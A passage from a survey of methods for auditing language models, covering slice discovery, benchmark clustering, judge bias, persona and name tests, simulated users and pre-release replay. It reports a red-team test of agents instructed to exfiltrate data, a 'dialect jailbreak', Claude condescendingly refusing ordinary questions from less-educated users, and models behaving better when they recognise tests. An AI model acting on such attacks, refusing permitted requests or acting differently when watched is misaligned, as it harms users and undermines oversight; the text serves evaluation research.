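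They then tried two public benchmarks. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 asks about long documents. The model got 84 of 150 questions right on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none. SliceLine, the exact search over combinations of attributes, had returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. A developer could easily have taken the LongBench slices for a serious weakness.

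In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one, a high density of names and similar phrases, exceeded a threshold based on decoys, but its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

Finding no pattern on the benchmarks is weak evidence that none exists. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern planted in each. JANUS confirmed a 15-point difference in less than 10% of simulations. It reached about 80% power only when the difference was 36 to 37 points for the controlled and MuSiQue audits, and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2. The planted property applied to about half the questions, so a difference affecting a smaller group would be even harder to detect. An audit of this size would almost certainly miss a gap like the 11 points between dialects in the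 customer-service experiment.

The researchers also compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, using the same holdout check for both. On the real results, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six patterns in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. They then shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no real patterns remained, and counted how often each method still confirmed one:

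| Audit | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

Increasing the number of decoys for LongBench v2 from 100 to 1,000 cut JANUS's rate to 3.7%, which is still higher than Benjamini–Hochberg's, so the decoys have no clear advantage over a standard test. The holdout check lowered both methods' rates. Without it, the LongBench v2 rates were 23.0% for JANUS and 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

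### A short list or a wide search

A test has more statistical power when it covers a short list of groups, fixed before anyone looks at the errors, than when it searches many groups. Suppose a chatbot that normally fails 10% of the time fails four of the seven people in a group. A result at least that bad would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, so it is strong evidence of a real failure if that was the only group tested and it was named in advance. In a search of 1,000 groups of seven, about three would look that bad by chance.

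Naming the group in advance also makes data easier to collect. A developer who suspects a problem with a group that makes up 1% of users can recruit 316 of its members, instead of waiting for them to turn up among 31,600 random users. The advantage disappears if the developer picks the group after seeing the errors, for example because it looked the worst of 1,000, even if the developer reports only that one test.

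Testing every candidate group on all the data is sometimes better than searching one part of the data and testing on the rest. With 100,000 random cases, the example group would have about 1,000 members, and testing all 1,000 candidate groups on all the data would have a power of about 85%. Searching one half and testing the 20 worst candidates on the other half would have a power of at most 72%. Holding data back is more useful when nobody can list the candidates beforehand, as when a person describes a cluster after reading its errors.

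A wide search can still succeed when there is plenty of data and the gaps are large. Bissoto and colleagues had 22,281 test X-rays, and their clustering produced only 15 candidate groups, the smallest with 223 images. Accuracy on 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining X-rays, compared with 8 of 17 groups based on recorded traits. The largest gap was 26 percentage points, compared with 5 in the worked example.

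*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because it had too few people in the group, and that the audit's report would look the same in each case. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* therefore recommends publishing each group's size and the smallest gap the test could have detected, and calling a group "unresolved" when the data cannot settle the question. When auditors have reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, it advises them to look at how the system makes its decisions and which features it uses.

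## Finding weaknesses in models that give open-ended answers

Slice discovery starts from a list of errors. When answers are open-ended, that list usually comes from a language-model judge, so the judge's mistakes look like errors by the model being tested.

Test data are also a problem. A chatbot has no fixed task, so developers mostly test it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. Nobody chose those questions to match what users ask or how they write.

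### Sorting questions by capability

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's questions by the skill they test. Its input is the evaluated model's score on each question. A language model writes a short phrase describing the skill each question requires. EvalTree turns these phrases into embeddings, clusters them with k-means, and keeps dividing the clusters until each contains a single question. A language model then works up the resulting tree, writing a description of each cluster that covers all its parts.

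To find weaknesses, EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy on each cluster is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a cluster only if all its sizeable parts are also below the threshold. If a model does badly on abstract algebra but well on simple arithmetic, EvalTree searches further down the tree instead of reporting "algebra". On one mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of questions on using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

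Zeng and colleagues checked the weaknesses EvalTree found on questions they had held back. Models did worse on the skills EvalTree identified than on those identified by two earlier methods. They also ran EvalTree on real chatbot requests, scoring each answer by whether it beat a rival model's, and the weaknesses it found also appeared in two other collections of conversations. But EvalTree does not correct for the number of clusters it tests, so some of the weaknesses it reports may be due to chance unless the user sets a stricter threshold.

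Questions that require similar skills are not always equally hard for a model. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models' scores to decide how to divide the questions. At each step, a language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes ten ways to divide the questions into two to five sets. TIDE favours the division that makes each model's scores most uniform within the sets and shows the largest differences between models. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right. Dividing them into halves with 90% and 30% right reduces the variance of its scores from 0.24 to an average of 0.15 within the halves. TIDE would favour this over a division with 60% right in both halves, which would leave the variance at 0.24.

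Chen and colleagues took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, built the trees on half and tested the weaknesses on the other half. Across five models, the rank correlation between the severity of the weaknesses in the two halves averaged about 0.89, compared with 0.39 when they ran EvalTree on the same data. Each final set had to contain at least 100 questions, so a tree could have at most 15, which makes the rank correlation noisy. The correlation can also be high when the weaknesses are small. When TIDE chose among the proposed divisions at random, the correlation was still 0.93, but accuracy on the weak sets was only 1.5 points below average instead of 13.6.

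TIDE can show what a model has become worse at after an update. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored within 0.7 points of each other on a reading-comprehension benchmark, but GPT-5.4 was 41.2 points worse at calculations with large numbers. All of these questions had fixed answers, though, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on open-ended questions.

### Concepts inside the model

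In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses using the model's internal concepts. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each list into one where only a few numbers are nonzero, each ideally standing for one concept. Software then gives each concept a written label.

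The model's score on a concept is its average score on the benchmark questions, weighted by how strongly each question activates the concept. If a concept has an activation of 3 on a question the model got wrong and 1 on a question it got right, the score is 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 25%. The researchers scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B this way on ten benchmarks, and the lowest-scoring concepts included politely refusing inappropriate requests and keeping professional boundaries.

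The method also showed that about 1% of the model's concepts did not appear in any of the ten benchmarks, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Leaving out that concept matters for groups of users whose requests are often unclear, because asking for more information could prevent misunderstandings like those in *MonitrLLM*'s conversations.

Bohacek and colleagues did not check the weaknesses on new questions in their main tests. They repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the questions each time, and the scores barely changed. A sparse autoencoder from a different model produced similar themes, and some of the weaknesses, such as reasoning about palindromes, were already known. These checks show the results are stable, but a concept could still score badly only because it tends to appear in hard questions. The method also cannot find a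 weakness involving a concept the model does not represent.

### Writing new tests

Benchmarks contain only questions that somebody has already written. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new ones, starting from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. A language model either changes details of a question, to see whether the failure recurs, or writes a question on a topic unlike those already covered. It can run code and search the web to work out the correct answer.

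A tree search decides which question to build on next by giving each one a priority:

priority = share of its follow-up questions that the model failed + β × √(ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to the question)

The first term favours questions that have led to failures, and the second favours questions the search has rarely visited. Suppose two questions have the same parent, which the search has visited 20 times, and the model has failed half of the follow-ups to each. If β is 1 and the search has visited one question 4 times and the other 16 times, their priorities are 1.37 and 0.93, so the search tries the less visited one.

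ProbeLLM then clusters the failures, using embeddings of each question together with a description of what went wrong. A language model describes each cluster. It is given typical failures and borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. The pairs make the description less likely to fit many questions the tested model can answer.

Across five benchmarks, the 12 models failed between 31% and 90% of the new questions. These figures do not estimate how often users would see a failure, because the search is designed to find failures. Huang and colleagues checked the final descriptions by asking people whether they were faithful, specific and useful. This is weaker evidence than measuring the failure rate on another set of questions that match the descriptions.

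Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a correct response can look like a failure, and the search may then generate more questions like that one. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the new questions on average, so if 6% of the reference answers were wrong, those errors could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures. ProbeLLM excludes open-ended questions, which Huang and colleagues leave for future work.

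A developer can also train the model that writes the questions. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this to test models that answer questions about images. Its system, AuditDM, rewards an "auditor" model during training for producing questions and altered images on which the tested model disagrees with a panel of other models. The trained auditor exposed an error in 91.1% of 20,000 attempts, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. Two stronger models supplied the correct answers for this test, and people decided the cases where those two models disagreed.

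The errors involved skills such as reading clocks, counting and recognising colours. Because the reward depends on disagreement between models, AuditDM tends to miss failures that all the models share. For example, if every model on the panel misunderstood a dialect in the same way, the auditor would get no reward for finding that failure.

### Grouping questions by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions by which models fail them. If the same models fail a history question and a programming question, and the others pass both, the two questions may expose the same weakness. Saban collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 questions and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. Saban then grouped these into 25 clusters, based mainly on which models passed and failed each question, with a small weight on the question's meaning. Most clusters contained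 questions from more than one benchmark.

Saban tested the clusters on new models instead of new questions. He built them from the results of 17 models, then used 50 questions spread across the clusters to rank the weaknesses of the one model left out. The rank correlation with that model's true weaknesses averaged 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions. With 500 questions, random selection did almost as well. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and he filled the gaps with each model's average, so some clusters may partly reflect missing data.

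FailureScope also works on conversations. In a set of 363 difficult conversations, the largest cluster contained 162, mostly the longest ones, and all five models tested failed them. A developer could reasonably conclude that the models struggle with long conversations, but would still not know which users tend to have them.

### From a weak skill to a failed group

Most of the weaknesses these methods find are in particular skills or topics, partly because of how the methods work. EvalTree instructs its language model to describe the skill a question requires and leave out the question's specific content. A question in standard English and the same question in a beginner's English would probably get similar descriptions and end up in the same cluster, even if the model being tested could answer only one of them. TIDE suggests eight ways to divide questions, such as by topic, complexity or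 answer format, and none concerns the person asking.

Some of the methods could find differences between groups of users if the test data contained them. For example, a sparse autoencoder might have a concept for a particular dialect, and FailureScope might group questions whose wording causes certain models to fail. Slices that mention people are not enough to show which users a model fails. The largest weakness TIDE found, 37.9 points below average, was on a benchmark about social stereotypes, but the people in those questions are characters, not users.

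To find out whether a weakness means that the model fails a group, a developer needs to know how often the group's members need the skill and how well the model does when they ask in their own words. The group's failure rate is a sum over all topics:

group's failure rate = Σ (share of the group's questions on a topic × failure rate on those questions)

Suppose a search finds that a chatbot fails 30% of questions about tenancy law and 5% of questions about everything else. Recent immigrants ask about tenancy law in 4% of their questions, and other users in 2%. If the way each group words its questions doesn't affect the failure rates, the chatbot fails 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 5% = 6.0% of the immigrants' questions and 5.5% of everyone else's. The gap between the groups is only half a percentage point, even though the chatbot has a serious weakness on a topic that matters more to immigrants.

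The difference looks larger when counted per person. If everyone asks 100 questions a year, an immigrant asks four about tenancy and another user asks two. If the errors are independent, 76% of immigrants get at least one wrong answer about tenancy, compared with 51% of other users.

Now suppose that many of the immigrants write in a second language, and that the chatbot fails 50% of their tenancy questions and 8% of their other questions. Their overall failure rate rises to 9.7%, and the gap between them and everyone else grows to 4.2 points. Most of that gap would remain if the developer made the chatbot as reliable on tenancy as on other topics, because it would still fail 8% of the immigrants' questions and 5% of everyone else's.

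The effect of wording differs between topics, so a developer cannot measure it once and apply the result to all of them. In the study that rewrote test questions in beginners' English, accuracy fell about twice as much on school mathematics as on common-sense questions. Tests that vary the user's traits can measure such effects, and real conversations can show what people ask about, but benchmark scores alone provide neither kind of information.

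### Judge errors that create or hide a gap

A judge that makes more mistakes with one group can create a false gap in failure rates or hide a real one. In the table's two invented examples, the measured failure rate includes both the real failures the judge catches and the good answers it wrongly marks as failures.

| Example | Users | True failure rate | Failures caught | Good answers marked as failures | Measured failure rate |
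|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | Standard English | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| False gap | Dialect | 10% | 90% | 12% | 19.8% |
| Hidden gap | Standard English | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Hidden gap | Dialect | 20% | 45% | 2% | 10.6% |

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the bias in a comparison depends on how the judge's errors differ between the groups, not on the judge's overall accuracy. If dialect speakers made up 2% of users in the second example, the judge would grade 97% of all answers correctly but completely hide that the chatbot fails dialect speakers twice as often as other users.

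Collecting more test questions would not help, because a larger sample reduces random variation but not a judge's systematic errors (*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, 2026). Correcting the scores can also go wrong if the correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate everywhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for two models can reverse which one appears better. In the hidden-gap example, correcting both groups' scores with the judge's error rates for standard English would give failure rates of 10.0% and 9.8%, so the gap would remain hidden.

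Saban found errors of both kinds when he tested whether AI agents would follow instructions to send data out of a secure environment. He compared a judge's verdicts with records of what the agents had done:

| Attack | Model | Successful according to the judge | Data actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy mental load | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Heavy mental load | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 0% |
| Instructions split into steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
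| Instructions split into steps | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 92% |

In the first attack, the agents described running the harmful script without running it, and the judge treated the descriptions as real runs. That created a false gap of 27 points between the models. In the second attack, the judge missed all of Sonnet's failures. Judges are more reliable when they have something to check an answer against. In ProbeLLM's tests, where the judge had a reference answer, its verdicts matched the human reviewers' in every case they examined.

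Human judges can create false weaknesses too. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a cluster of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who tried to fix this apparent weakness might make the model less safe.

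Judges also score the same content differently depending on its language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports differences of about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew scoring highest. That is several times the difference that Zhou and colleagues associated with one more point of fluency in English. Comparing raw scores across languages could therefore make the chatbot look better in Hindi than it is.

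*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges performed better in European languages than in Asian and African ones, with larger gaps on cultural and social subjects than on science and technology. A model could therefore seem weak on a topic for speakers of one language because the judge is worse at assessing that topic in their language. The paper compared whole languages, so the errors may be smaller for dialects of English.

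A stronger judge helps but does not solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the weakest judge tested changed its verdict 32% of the time when the order of two answers was reversed, compared with 12% to 15% for some of the stronger ones. A majority vote among copies of the same judge helps less than expected, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

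A developer can test a judge by showing it the same answer twice, once with the user's question in standard English and once with the question in a dialect. If the score changes, the judge is reacting to the wording of the question. Some changes may be justified, since a beginner might need a simpler answer, so people would still have to check a sample of them.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead applies multicalibration to the judge's confidence that one answer is better than another. On five datasets, this reduced known biases and improved the judge's performance. The method still needs human preferences to calibrate against. If nobody has thought of a group, these preferences may include too few of its conversations to correct the judge's scores for that group, and the search for the group uses those scores.

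## Testing a model with user traits named in advance

Testers can reword a question to test a chatbot as well as the judge that grades its answers. In a counterfactual test, the tester keeps the request the same, changes what the model can tell about the user, and compares the answers. The change might be a line of biography, a different first name or less fluent English.

Because each request appears in both versions, differences in what groups ask about cannot affect the result. The tester also doesn't have to wait for members of a small group to turn up in the data. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions twice, failing 100 when the user is described as a native speaker and 150 when the user is described as a second-language writer. Suppose also that it fails 90 of the questions both times, 10 only for the native speaker and 60 only for the second-language writer. If the description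 made no difference, the 70 questions it failed only once should divide about evenly between the two versions, and a split of 60 to 10 would almost never happen by chance.

### Stated biographies

Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered each question with a biography and, as a control, without one.

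On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control. The effect was weaker on SciQ, where GPT-4's differences were not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country of origin made little difference to GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians. When users had little education, all three models did significantly worse on at least one of the two tests.

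Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% in the control. The other two models refused these users no more often than in the control. Among Claude's refusals to less educated users, the researchers judged 43.74% to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. One refusal described a question's terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude often answered the refused questions correctly when other users asked them.

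Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models have the same gaps.

The closest recent test is about emotional support. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm gay" or "I'm Muslim" to the beginning of social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. Six models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, replied to every version. The researchers found only small differences in how often the models refused, recognised a risk of suicide or gave crisis contacts.

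But several models were more likely to blame the distress on assumed hardship connected with the person's identity when that identity was marginalised. Someone who mentioned being gay and was upset about work might get a sympathetic reply about the difficulties of being gay. A test that counted only refusals and crisis contacts would have missed this. Unlike the biography study, the experiment also included control posts that began with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", which show how much a reply changes when the user mentions any personal detail.

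A model can give worse answers to more educated users. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well two models predicted drug side effects for 25 personas. One, a small medical model called Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was less accurate for postgraduates and people with private insurance than for people with less education or unstable housing. A developer who checked only the groups that usually fare badly would have missed the lower accuracy.

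### Names

Eloundou and colleagues changed only the user's first name. ChatGPT can store a name in its memory or receive it through custom instructions, a profile that users write about themselves. The researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They left out later messages because those depended on the chatbot's original answers.

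GPT-4o graded the answers of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The grades showed no statistically significant differences in quality between the two genders or among the four races.

The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman would get education projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, the reverse would happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

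The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of conversations. It was higher for some tasks, especially writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. When the researchers ran the same test on versions of four models from before the last stage of training, they found roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias, which suggests that the low rates were not simply due to an insensitive test.

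When the judge was told which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after the researchers swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups and asking the judge which answer would stereotypically go to which group. Its ratings then correlated strongly with people's ratings for gender (0.86), but only weakly for comparisons between Hispanic and white names (0.34), so the findings on race are less certain.

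A developer can train a classifier to guess the user's group from the answer instead of using a judge. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, did this with three small open models' replies to library emails signed with names typical of different groups. The classifiers could not detect the sender's race, and they could detect sex in only one model and one type of library, because of a difference in the greeting. The method compares words, so it could miss a wrong date or a less useful book recommendation.

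OpenAI has continued to test for this kind of bias, and OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

### Unexpected differences between chosen groups

A tester who has chosen two groups may still not know what to compare. Eloundou and colleagues' bias enumeration algorithm uses a language model to look for differences that nobody has specified.

The language model reads seven requests at a time, each with one answer per group, and lists differences that occur more than once. It isn't told what the groups are. Each description is limited to six words, which discourages details that apply to only one conversation. After many rounds, the model merges similar descriptions and turns them into questions such as "Which response uses simpler language?" It then answers each question for every pair of answers in a much larger set. The algorithm keeps the differences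 that remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of questions. A final step rates how harmful these differences are.

Across 100,000 requests, the judge said the answer to the user with the female name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half; 50% would mean no difference between the groups. In stories, main characters were slightly more likely to be female for users with female names, and the tone was slightly darker for users with male names. No single user could notice such differences, and most would do little harm.

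People often disagreed with the judge about these features. In one case, the judge rated one of two grammar corrections as certainly simpler in language, while human raters slightly preferred the other. Across the sample, the judge's ratings for simple language had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's ratings. Eloundou and colleagues therefore treat the results as a demonstration of the method.

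Like slice discovery, the algorithm starts with examples and finds a description, but it describes the answers, whereas a slice describes the inputs. It could reveal that a chatbot gives older people vaguer advice even if no one had suspected vagueness, but only if someone had decided to compare older and younger people.

### The user's own writing

Biographies and names leave the request itself unchanged, but many users reveal something about themselves only through how they write. Zhou and colleagues tested this by translating Chinese requests into more and less fluent English. Their dataset of 190,911 translations, FABLE, separately varies content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation.

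They estimated a difference of up to 0.14 points on the five-point scale for each level of a quality, so a request three levels lower on the most influential quality would get an answer about 0.42 points worse. That is twice the benefit they associated with a tenfold increase in model size.

The 34 models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But when a request had thin content, poor organisation or limited vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness. All the requests involved writing, such as drafting a letter or improving a text, so someone who asks for help because their English is weak may get a weaker letter than a fluent writer would.

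When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, a request's organisation made almost no difference to the quality of the answer, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. For fiction requests, richer vocabulary was also associated with worse answers.

The "content" quality is also hard to interpret, because lowering it can change what the user is asking for. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the original meaning, so some of the meaning was lost. The judge saw a good translation of the original request, so it could mark an answer down for omitting something the model had never been told. That is still a bad result for the user, but to fix it the model would have to ask what the user meant, not just become more tolerant of mistakes.

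### Why the tests disagree

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found large gaps, while Eloundou and colleagues found no difference in quality. These results are compatible because a first name suggests a person's gender and perhaps their race, while a biography can state that someone has little education and speaks poor English. The tasks also differed. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit misconceptions, so a small change in how a model treats the user can change its answer. Most everyday requests to ChatGPT are less sensitive to such changes.

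The same trait can have different effects depending on how the model learns about it. Eloundou and colleagues found that gender stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions.

Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with dialect by asking two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. One version of the prompt began with a biography describing the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man. Another had no biography but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard English. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user than the white one when given the biographies. Refusals almost disappeared when the prompts used dialect instead, which the researchers call a "dialect jailbreak".

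The raw counts suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. About 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is an unfinished sentence. Each version had about 2,200 prompts:

| What the model could tell about the user | Evasions by Gemma 3 |
|---|---|
| Biography: Black | 630 |
| Biography: white or Singaporean | 848 (about 424 each) |
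| Instruction in African American Vernacular English | 116 |
| Instruction in standard English, no biography | 95 |
| Instruction in Singaporean English | 16 |

Without a biography, Gemma evaded slightly more requests in African American Vernacular English than in standard English, so most of the fall in refusals came from removing the biography rather than adding the dialect. The user's stated race still mattered, since the Black biography led to about 50% more evasions than the average of the other two biographies.

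In the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent did worse with real speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of standard English. A developer who only tested the model by putting a single line of the dialect before a Wikipedia sentence might conclude that its speakers get good service, but that test is very different from a whole conversation in which the customer has to explain a problem.

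Most of these tests treat a difference between the answers as a warning sign. This makes sense for a science question to which the user's identity is irrelevant, but less sense for health advice. In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, an answer that was safe for most people could be unsafe for a vulnerable user. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would pass a test for equal treatment but still fail the vulnerable users. The tester therefore has to decide, for each task and trait, whether the answer should change.

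### Combining traits

Counterfactual tests make it easier to study people with several traits, because the tester can create as many examples as the statistics require. The number of combinations is still a problem. Goel and colleagues needed about 251,000 answers to test 16 versions of each post, and no version combined two identities.

Testing each trait separately and adding up the effects would not be reliable. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models with multiple-choice questions about short texts describing people. When the texts contained enough information to answer and combined race with social class, the models were more accurate if the correct answer matched a stereotype. When such texts combined race with gender, five of the six models were more accurate if the correct answer contradicted a stereotype.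 The questions were about people in the texts, not the models' users, but they show that results for one pair of traits may not apply to another.

*Prompt Fairness* describes a test in which Llama 2 rewrote questions in the supposed styles of white and Black men and women, and a small model then answered them. The small model's accuracy was 70% for both white styles, 75% for the Black male style and 60% for the Black female style. Averaging by race gives 70% for the white styles and 67.5% for the Black styles, which hides the 15-point gap between the Black male and Black female styles. This is weak evidence about real users, because Llama 2's imitation of how a Black woman writes may be little more than a stereotype.

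### Invented users and real ones

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their study. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and models tend to exaggerate when they portray people, so the real gaps could be smaller. People also rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, although a chatbot with memory may already have the same facts stored.

A more basic problem is that the tester writes a complete and clear question, which real users often don't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (from Cohere)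 or whatever they would normally use, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
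| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better at choosing care than the control group, and worse at naming conditions. In the conversations, information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

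Simulated patients succeeded more often than real people did, and they poorly predicted which problems real people would find difficult. Each of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem had ten simulated conversations. In 26 combinations, the simulated patients either all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care, whereas real people's answers varied much more. The simulated results for naming medical conditions had no relationship to the real ones.

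The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. It also tested the general public, so it does not show which groups had the most trouble. But if some people find it harder to describe their symptoms, a test that gives the model a complete description and a biography of the user would miss that problem.

Simulated users can also represent some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the customer-service agent succeeded with simulated users 50% of the time on average. The agent's success rate was almost the same with real speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 percentage points lower with real speakers of African American Vernacular English. The match for Standard American English speakers was partly luck, because the simulation made some tasks look too easy and others too hard. In a separate test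 on the full set of tasks, using a different language model to play the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on similar tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration, which made the agents look better than they were. They also gave more positive feedback than the real people did. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports that results differed greatly when researchers repeated a simulated experiment with people, partly because people often settled for a good-enough answer.

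Simulations are still useful for finding possible problems quickly, but developers should check them with people from the groups concerned. This need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time.

### Traits nobody chose

Checking with real people still requires knowing whom to recruit. Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied education, English proficiency and country, while Eloundou and colleagues studied gender and race but not age or social class. Once somebody has thought of a trait, adding it to a test is often easy, because ChatGPT's custom instructions accept any profile and Eloundou and colleagues published the wording needed to imitate those instructions.

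But some traits are hard to convey realistically. A name cannot show that someone has diabetes or struggles to read. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of conversations. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that information other than names probably affects the answers too. Changing the name also leaves the message unchanged, so the test cannot detect failures caused by what a group asks about or how its members write.

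A chatbot could therefore pass every test described here and still do badly for people who dictate their questions because they cannot type. Speech recognition makes different mistakes than second-language writers do, and none of these tests included speech recognition mistakes.

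## Replaying real conversations before release

Real conversations contain dictated questions and other inputs that testers never think of. A developer whose chatbot is already in use can rerun past conversations using a new model to see how it answers before releasing it. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and published a detailed study of it in June 2026.

### How the replay works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues first pick user messages at random from an existing model's recent conversations. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. For example, if someone sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a rash and the fourth is picked, the unreleased GPT-5.4 answers the fourth message after reading the first three and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

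Software searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list. The researchers add any important ones and write grading instructions for each kind. They then freeze the instructions so that nobody can change the definition of a failure to make a forecast look better. A language-model judge (GPT-5 Thinking) grades the new answers, and the share it flags is the forecast for the released model. After release, the same judge grades a sample of the model's real answers.

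Replay produces forecasts, such as 25 hateful answers per 100,000, that can be checked against everyday use, whereas a score on a set of difficult prompts does not predict everyday behaviour. Replay also makes tests harder for a model to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

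### How accurate the forecasts were

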